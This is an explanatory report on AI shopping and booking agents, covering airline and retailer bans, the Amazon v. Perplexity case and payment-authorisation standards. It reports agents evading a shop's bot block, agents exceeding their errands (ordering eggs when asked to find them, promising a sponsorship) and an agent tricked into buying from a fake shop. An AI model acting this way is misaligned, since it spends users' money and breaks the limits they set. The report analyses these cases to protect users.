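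It also cited federal rules that require passengers to confirm at check-in that their bags don't contain banned items such as explosives. An assistant on a cloud computer can't check what is in the suitcase, which is a good reason to make passengers check in themselves, but not to stop an assistant from buying the ticket.

United's ban covers its website and app, browser extensions that act for a customer, and bookings through travel agencies and price-comparison sites. Travellers may still use AI to plan a trip and compare fares, but a human has to complete the checkout. United also changed its contract of carriage, the agreement between airline and passenger, to prohibit reservations managed by AI. The airline reserved the right to cancel these reservations without notice, but promised to honour bookings made before 11 November.

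The right to cancel creates a new way for a user to lose money. Suppose an assistant books the flight its user wanted for $300, and United cancels the reservation shortly before departure. If the only remaining seat costs $700, the user pays $400 more even after a full refund. Colhoun cautions that United has reserved this right but has not necessarily cancelled every such booking. United plans to direct customers to help when an agent does something unintended, according to Yeni Şafak's *United Airlines restricts third-party AI agents over data risks*.

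United has a commercial motive too. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines were partly worried that AI intermediaries might eventually seek payment for bookings, and United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, confirmed this, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents*. Airline analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United didn't want another intermediary, perhaps one more powerful than Google or the online travel agencies. Flight searches also cost airlines money, and agents can run many of them.

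Other travel companies are more open to AI assistants. Southwest lets ChatGPT users see its flights and reach its website through the app, and Expedia and Booking are working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. The companies chose these partnerships, so the deals don't show that Southwest would accept any assistant with a customer's password. But they give travellers who like using assistants a reason to book with these companies instead of United. Harteveldt expects United's fares to remain easy to find, but says blocking agents won't make them easier to find.

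### Amazon v. Perplexity

A lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser has tested whether a shop can use hacking law to keep out an assistant that its customers have authorised. Amazon (2025) set out its side in a letter telling Perplexity to stop. Perplexity had earlier operated in the store through Amazon accounts it managed, and according to the letter, it had agreed to halt its agents there unless the companies reached terms. Comet then began logging in to customers' own accounts.

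Amazon blocked Comet's digital fingerprint, and Perplexity released an update to evade the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a temporary ban, finding strong evidence that Comet's assistant entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The judge had earlier indicated that it was a close call. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls calling the decision "shockingly poor". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the ban during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

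To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show both that Perplexity had accessed its computers and that the access was unauthorised. The appeals court addressed only access. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned for the court that the law applies to people and companies, and that the user accessed Amazon with the assistant as a tool. Because the law is mainly criminal, courts also resolve its ambiguities against liability. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could expose users to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon.

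The court therefore never decided whether a customer's permission overrides a shop's refusal, and its ruling does not establish that users may send any assistant they like. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically right.

An older Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favours the shop on that question. Power had its users' permission to send messages through Facebook, but the court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and is then banned from the bank. That person needs permission from both the friend and the bank. Smith didn't reject this reasoning, but noted that the 2016 court had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

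The older case may therefore still matter for assistants such as Instinct and Grok Bot, which work on cloud computers. Their companies provide the machines that contact the shop, so they would find it harder to argue that only the user gained access. Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court and left open whether Perplexity might control its assistant in a way that counted as access.

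Smith also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. This is a problem for customers because, under the reasoning that helped Perplexity, they are the ones accessing the store, and they have agreed to Amazon's terms. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a small purchase, but it could close their account.

Amazon had little evidence of harm. It argued that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, which the court considered too abstract. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. This evidence didn't justify an urgent ban, but the court's findings don't show that Comet was safe. Guardio had got it to buy a watch from a fake shop.

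The March ban is gone, but Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity continues. In September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). By 1 December the district judge had dismissed part of the amended case but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

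Amazon can block an assistant it recognises without a court order. It began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated terms they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials.

### Whose permission should count

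One argument for treating the customer's permission as enough is that people already let a partner or an office assistant order things for them, and few would think of asking the shop first. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout. Amazon replied that Comet's assistant goes further because it acts on its own. That is true, and it makes Comet riskier than Safari. But much of the risk falls on the customer, who chose to use Comet, so it isn't obvious why the shop should decide whether to allow it.

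Amazon compares assistants with food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits only partly, because a delivery app offers the restaurant's food to the public, while Muse enters the account of an existing Amazon customer.

Amazon could make a better argument from cost, since the provider has to handle the extra searches, complaints and returns that another company's product creates. This is a good reason to limit how much an assistant can do, or perhaps to charge its maker, but a weaker reason to ban it.

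Requiring assistants to identify themselves with a label seems a reasonable minimum. A shop that knew it was dealing with software could ask the customer to confirm an order directly. But a label also makes an assistant easy to block, and Smith treated Perplexity's decision not to use one as central to the dispute. If shops ban assistants that identify themselves, only evasive makers will keep access. A labelling rule would probably work better if shops couldn't refuse an assistant merely for having a label.

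Providers also compete with the assistants they exclude. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Citi's new terms exempt the bank's own tools. Perplexity says Amazon really objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon says agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without considering their history. Both complaints concern who influences what the customer sees. A shop's own assistant could misread "find" as "buy" just as easily as an outside one, though the shop can test its own software and cancel a mistaken order more easily.

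A successful block reduces G to nothing at that provider, which prevents overreach but also stops the assistant from doing the errand. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the account. Suppose an assistant saves a traveller $10 worth of time on each booking, and one booking in 200 goes wrong at a cost of $400. The expected loss is $2 per booking, so the traveller gains $8 on average. If it saves $3 worth of time on a bank transfer and one transfer in 2,000 sends $20,000 to the wrong place, the expected loss is $10, so the customer is $7 worse off on average. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a ban is easier to defend at a bank than at a grocery shop.

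If an assistant saves a traveller $10 worth of time, the airline receives none of that benefit, but it has to deal with the traveller if the booking goes wrong. It may therefore block an assistant that benefits its customers on average, unless enough of them would switch to a competitor.

Blocking could also push people towards tools with fewer safeguards. A user who can no longer use Muse at a shop might install OpenClaw instead and let it control their everyday browser. They would lose Muse's separate checker and activity record, and the shop would find the assistant harder to detect. This is a prediction, and a provider couldn't easily confirm it by counting blocked logins, because the count would fall whether users gave up on assistants or switched to ones the provider didn't recognise.

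## Access and payment limits that fit the task

A service can issue an assistant a credential that covers its task and little else, instead of blocking it or letting it use a password to do almost everything the customer can. An assistant comparing egg prices needs access that doesn't include placing orders. If it is also buying the eggs, it needs a payment method that works only for that purchase. The technology for both exists, but it does little to protect users who leave the assistant's wider access in place.

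### How OAuth replaces a shared password

OAuth, the standard behind most buttons for connecting an app, lets a user share part of an account without sharing the password. For example, when a user wants an assistant to see their calendar, the assistant sends them to the calendar provider with a request that identifies the assistant and the requested access. The user signs in on the provider's own page, where a consent screen lists that access. If they agree, the provider issues the assistant an access token.

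A token's scope is the access it grants, and the provider enforces that scope whatever the assistant's model does. If the scope only allows reading events, the assistant can't delete one, even if the model misinterprets its instructions or follows malicious ones on a web page. The user can also cancel one app's access in the provider's settings without changing the password or affecting other connected apps.

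An app can keep its access after an access token expires. In an example from *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, the token lasts one hour. But providers often also issue a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again, so the permission can last for months. This is how the shop in Luitel's example could accept an order weeks after the user had connected the assistant.

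Scopes are also coarse, because a provider writes them in advance for all its users and can't anticipate each errand. A shop's scope for placing orders would normally allow any quantity, whether one carton of eggs or forty. Gmail's permission for managing drafts also allows sending, so a user who wants an assistant only to draft emails has to rely on the assistant's maker to prevent it from sending them.

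### Requests that name an action and an amount

RFC 9396, a standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, lets an app request much more specific permissions. In its main example, an app requests permission to pay €123.50 to "Merchant A" and includes the merchant's account number. The bank shows the user these details and enforces what the user approved. If a request contains a type or field that the bank doesn't recognise, the bank must reject it.

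A grocery shop could use the same format to list searching, filling a basket and placing an order as separate actions. Fowler's request to find eggs would have needed only the first two, so the shop would have refused an order. If he had then decided to buy, Operator could have asked for permission to place one order of up to $35 for delivery to his home address. The granted authority, G, would have stayed close to the intended authority, I, at both stages.

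An app can also request a token that covers less than the user has approved. An assistant's maker could therefore give the model a search-only token for a price comparison, even if the user had also approved ordering. This would prevent the unwanted order in Luitel's example, provided the maker's software correctly recognised the errand as a search. The user's original approval would stay in force, so the software could get a wider token later.

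The format lets an app request more access than it needs. If an app lists contacts and photos in a single entry and asks to read and write, it gets read and write access to both. An app that needs only to read contacts and change photos should use two entries, but nothing forces its developers to do this.

RFC 9396 also leaves each service to define its own request types. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) notes that the standard gives apps no way to discover these types, so developers have to agree on them separately. The draft proposes that services publish descriptions of the types and tell an app which details are missing from its request. An assistant would need something like this to use a shop whose developers have never dealt with the assistant's maker.

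### Bank connections that can't move money

Read-only access is easier to define for a bank account than for most shops, because looking at a balance and sending a payment are clearly different actions. With an open banking connection, the customer signs in at the bank and chooses what to share, and the bank issues a token for that information. Citi's approved providers retrieve information this way.

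Schwab is developing a connection that would let outside AI tools retrieve balances and do research but not start transactions, according to IBTimes UK. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Schwab has to refuse transactions itself because MCP doesn't make a connection read-only, so another company's MCP connection may allow them.

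These connections are enough for an assistant to summarise someone's spending, but not to pay their electricity bill. They also don't limit what the assistant does with the information, as Shane Mac found when a bot posted his balances to his colleagues.

### Prepaid and single-use cards

A prepaid card is the simplest way to limit a payment. The user loads it with, say, $40 and gives the assistant that card's number instead of their main card's. The issuer declines a payment if the card is inactive or doesn't have enough money on it. A single-use card number stops working after one purchase, and some issuers let the customer set a maximum amount or restrict the number to one shop.

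The card issuer normally sees the shop and the total but not the items, so a $40 limit can't stop an assistant from buying $40 worth of chocolate instead of eggs. The limit also has to leave room for delivery, tax and the extra amount that grocery services often reserve in case they substitute a more expensive item. If the user sets it too low, some orders they wanted will be declined.

### Visa's payment tokens and ChatGPT

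A network token is a substitute card number that a card network such as Visa can link to a particular assistant and purchase. Visa (2026) announced in June that it would bring these tokens to ChatGPT, with controls such as spending limits, permitted types of shop and required approvals. The Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* reported that Visa had already embedded its network in ChatGPT. But Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that the companies hadn't said when the integration would fully launch or which shops would take part.

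In rough outline, Visa's wider system for AI purchases requires the user to confirm an instruction with a passkey, a secret on their device that they unlock with a fingerprint or similar check. The assistant's maker must register with Visa, which checks the assistant's digital signature when the assistant retrieves the payment details. Visa then compares the transaction with the instruction, such as a $500 ceiling for a hotel, and forwards the transaction to the user's bank only if everything matches, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*.

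According to Visa's developer documentation, the assistant can enter the token's details in a shop's guest checkout. The assistant doesn't need the customer's shop login, so it can't reach saved cards, store credit or old orders.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with Visa, Mastercard and American Express, followed in November. The card network issues a token only after the user approves the purchase, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* describes the token as single-use.

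Visa expects people to approve most purchases individually at first. Jack Forestell, its chief product and strategy officer, told the Associated Press that after a thousand approvals an agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" If the user agreed, the access and payment limits would have to prevent unwanted purchases on their own.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to record what a user authorised an assistant to buy. The system relies on digital signatures, which are made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a document and whether it has changed since.

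Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, describes a chain of signatures:

- The card provider signs a record that links the user's card to a key on their device. It lasts about a year.
- The user signs with that key. If they are present, they sign the final basket and price, and the approval lasts about 15 minutes. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign a set of limits and name the agent's key. Those limits last between 24 hours and 30 days.
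- An agent buying on its own signs the final purchase, which stays valid for about five minutes. The payment details go to the card network and the basket goes to the shop.

A fingerprint, a short code calculated from the basket's contents, links the payment to the basket and changes if anyone alters those contents. Before the purchase goes through, software checks the signatures and compares the amount, payee and shop with the user's limits. It doesn't enforce descriptions such as brand, colour and size, so an agent could buy blue shoes instead of red ones unless the limits also listed the exact products it could buy.

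Mastercard and three other companies used the system for a live flight purchase. Booked AI's travel agent found a flight, and the customer confirmed the booking and fare. Mastercard's system then linked this approval to the payment. The Paypers reports that the payment wouldn't have gone ahead if the details hadn't matched, and that another purchase would have needed new approval. Basis Theory held the real card details, so the agent never received the card number. In Basis Theory's guide, *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, the customer verifies the card with a one-time code and creates a passkey before approving a purchase.

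This shows that an airline can sell a ticket through such a system without replacing its existing booking software. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the companies reported a successful purchase but no attempt to buy the wrong ticket. The customer was also there to approve the exact fare, whereas an agent that buys overnight within set limits could make many more kinds of purchases that its user doesn't want.

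### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses two signed documents called mandates. The shop receives a Checkout Mandate, which authorises the agent to buy a particular basket, and the card provider and network receive a Payment Mandate, which authorises it to pay. The agent drafts both, but the user must see and approve them on a separate screen that runs on ordinary software rather than a language model. The shop also signs the basket, so the agent can't change the price unnoticed.

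Under AP2, if the user is present, they approve the finished basket and payment. Otherwise, they sign limits in advance and the agent signs the final mandates. In an example from AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and its companion document on payments, the user allows the agent to buy one pair of gold trainers in women's size 9 from one shop, within an hour and for up to $200. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment of $199.

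AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the shop to compare the basket with the user's limits before it completes the order. The card provider must check the payment before it releases any card details, and the shop's payment processor must check that those details are for this basket. If the shop's or card provider's check fails, the agent gets an error instead of an order or card details. All these checks must run in ordinary code, so a persuasive message can't change the result.

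Two weaknesses remain in how the agent uses the mandates. The rule against using one set of limits for several baskets is an instruction to the agent, even though the protocol elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so shops and card providers would be wise to check for reuse themselves. The agent also interprets the user's request before it drafts the limits. If it reads "find eggs" as "buy eggs", it will draft permission to buy them, and the user has to notice the mistake on the approval screen.

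### The eggs, the bikini and the sponsorship

The table applies these controls to three earlier cases as if the assistant could act only through the access they limit. In all three cases, the assistant had other ways to act.

| Control | Fowler's eggs | Benning's bikini | Heyneman's sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token that can't place orders or send messages | Stops the order | Stops the order | Stops the promise, and the negotiation too |
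| Prepaid card | Stops the order only if it holds less than $31.43 | No effect, because store credit pays | No effect on the promise |
| Visa token for an approved purchase | Stops the order, because Fowler approved none | Doesn't cover store credit, though guest checkout would keep it out of reach | No effect on the promise |
| Signed basket, as in Verifiable Intent or AP2 | Stops the order | Stops the order if the shop requires a signature even for store credit | No effect, unless the organisers require a signature too |

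A control on the order can stop purchases that a control on the payment can't. If Benning was right about the store credit, the bikini purchase didn't go through a card network, so no card limit could have stopped it. AP2's Checkout Mandate goes to the shop, which could refuse an unsigned order however the customer pays.

None of the payment controls would have prevented the Davos agreement, because the agent made it in messages. A detailed OAuth request could restrict whom an agent may contact, but could hardly restrict what it promises them. The organisers could have prevented the agreement without any new technology by refusing to treat anything as agreed until Heyneman signed it himself, but he couldn't make them do that.

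The assumption about a single way to act matters most for the eggs. Fowler could have given Operator a prepaid card with $10 on it, and Operator could still have charged the card saved with Instacart. If an assistant holds several credentials, its granted authority is everything that any of them permits:

G = G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ

Giving an assistant a narrow credential does not limit what it can buy with a card already saved at a shop. To prevent those purchases, the user has to remove the card, or the shop has to stop accepting it from assistants. But the shop can do that only if it recognises assistants, which is harder when they use the customer's own login, as Operator did with Fowler's.

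### What a $3,000 budget leaves open

Even when a control works perfectly, it enforces only the limits that have been set. PYMNTS gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can accept a nonrefundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges, all within the budget. The shopper may not have thought about refunds or agreed to give them up.

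Suppose a refundable trip costs $2,950, a nonrefundable one costs $2,600, and the shopper has a 20% chance of having to cancel. The refundable trip costs $2,360 on average (0.8 × $2,950), because the shopper gets the money back if they cancel. The nonrefundable trip always costs $2,600, which is $240 more. A spending limit high enough for the refundable trip also allows the nonrefundable one, and an agent trying to save money would probably choose the nonrefundable trip because its listed price is lower.

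*The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an article by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine about an early version of AP2, listed refundability among the things a user could specify. Version 0.2 has no refundability limit. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* cover the amount, total budget, payee, card, payment service, date and repeat use, and tie a payment to its basket. Limits on the basket cover the shop and the exact products. In the trainers example, the shop's signed basket states a 30-day return policy, but no standard limit checks it.

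Developers can add their own limits to AP2, such as a rule that accepts only refundable fares. Airlines would then have to describe refunds in a form that software could check. That seems achievable for refunds, but the user or the agent would still have to think of every condition that mattered. A traveller might also care about a six-hour layover, a shared bathroom or an airport two hours from the city.

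Total spending also needs a limit. If a $3,000 limit applies only to each payment, an agent allowed to make repeated payments could charge $2,000 for flights and another $2,000 for a hotel. AP2's budget limit prevents this by adding up what the agent has already spent.

A correct record of a purchase doesn't prove that the user wanted it. A signature shows that someone used the user's key to approve certain limits, but that person may have tapped through the screen out of fatigue, or the agent may have translated the request into the wrong limits. AP2's mandates have no standard field for the user's original words. Luitel suggests that the agent's maker keep those words with the structured limits so that an investigator can compare the two. Without them, a signed record might hurt the user in a dispute by making the purchase look fully authorised.

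Luitel mainly criticises AP2 for not settling who bears a loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone retrieves it later. The specification puts dispute resolution, retention and retrieval outside its scope, though it describes an automated way to retrieve Checkout Mandates as very useful. Leaving liability to the law and the card networks is reasonable, since a technical standard can't change a customer's rights. Leaving out retrieval is harder to defend, because evidence is of little use to a customer who can't get it.

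Visa faces a similar problem. Forestell says disputes will depend, as usual, on whether the customer intended the purchase and the shop processed it correctly. He acknowledges a new possibility, that something goes wrong in between even though both did their part, and says Visa is changing its tokens and data collection to prevent this. Better data might show where an agent went wrong, but someone would still have to cover the cost of a nonrefundable ticket.

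### What the Legal Context Protocol adds

The Legal Context Protocol records the terms of a sale. The American Arbitration Association, which handles disputes outside the courts, runs it with the company Integra Ledger. Before buying something, an agent retrieves the seller's terms and checks them against a digital fingerprint. The payment record includes this fingerprint, and both sides keep a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either can recalculate the fingerprint to show which version applied.

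For the holiday, this could prove that the fare was nonrefundable when the agent bought it. It could also help the agent avoid the fare, since it has the terms before paying. But it wouldn't show that the traveller accepted a nonrefundable fare. Legal Context Protocol leaves the customer's permission to systems such as Verifiable Intent, as described in *Relationship to Authorization Protocols*.

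At Level 1, the lowest level of the Legal Context Protocol, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead counts as consenting to them. Higher levels add the fingerprint, a digital signature, and links to services such as dispute resolution. Level 1 is convenient for sellers, but it doesn't solve the user's problem. If Heyneman's agent had found and accepted the sponsorship terms, a good record of them would mainly have helped the organisers.

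The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes the protocol as an audit trail that doesn't block transactions, but PYMNTS reports that it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The association helps run the protocol, so its description is more reliable. A company could add its own sign-off, but users shouldn't expect one from the protocol itself.

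### Who can use these controls in late 2026

OAuth is common for email, calendars and other large online services, but many shops still offer customers only a password. The newer payment systems have moved from announcements to limited use. Visa and Mastercard presented their first tokens for AI agents in spring 2025, according to BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You*. Clubic's *Visa veut permettre à l'IA de dépenser votre argent à votre place* reports that by June 2026 Visa's programme had more than 100 partners and over twenty European banks had joined tests of agent payments, though these figures don't show how many shoppers use the systems or how many purchases they make.

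OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but it launched Wallet only for adults in the United States with a Pro subscription and an eligible American card. Shops can accept Wallet's tokens without a new checkout, but their bot defences may block the assistant. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI has asked shops to recognise signed requests from agents through Web Bot Auth.

Verifiable Intent was still a draft, version 0.1, in spring 2026, but Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, promised to build it into Mastercard's payment system for agents within months. At least one customer has used it since, in the Booked AI purchase. AP2 has a published specification and works with a related Google-backed standard for online checkouts, but neither fact shows how many shops check its mandates. For now, a user can't assume that an unfamiliar shop supports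 any of these systems.

A US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 defines a type of agent whose authority to act for a user is limited and revocable, according to Luitel. The bill would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it wouldn't expressly require companies to link those records from the user's request to the final purchase.

### When a shop offers only a password

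A user can narrow an assistant's access without the shop's help. For a price comparison, it is best to give the assistant no login if the shop shows prices to visitors. If the search needs an account, the user can remove the saved cards first or, where the shop allows it, open a separate account with no cards, store credit or order history. This account should have its own password and preferably an email address that the assistant can't read.

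In the earlier grocery example, the login allowed a loss of up to $4,025: $4,000 on a saved card and $25 in store credit. Removing the card reduces this to $25. If the user wants the assistant to buy something and replaces the saved card with a prepaid one holding $40, the largest possible loss is $65. If one errand in a hundred goes wrong, the prepaid card cuts the maximum expected loss per errand from about $40 to 65 cents, even though the assistant is no more reliable.

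After the errand, the user should sign the assistant out. Many sites have an option to sign out of all devices, which is safer than assuming a new password will end every old session. Card alerts are also worth turning on, although they usually arrive after the payment.

For most purchases, the user can let the assistant search and fill the basket, then pay for it themselves. This takes a minute or two and lets them check the total and delivery address on the shop's site before paying. They should also decline the shop's offer to save the card, or the assistant will be able to use it next time.
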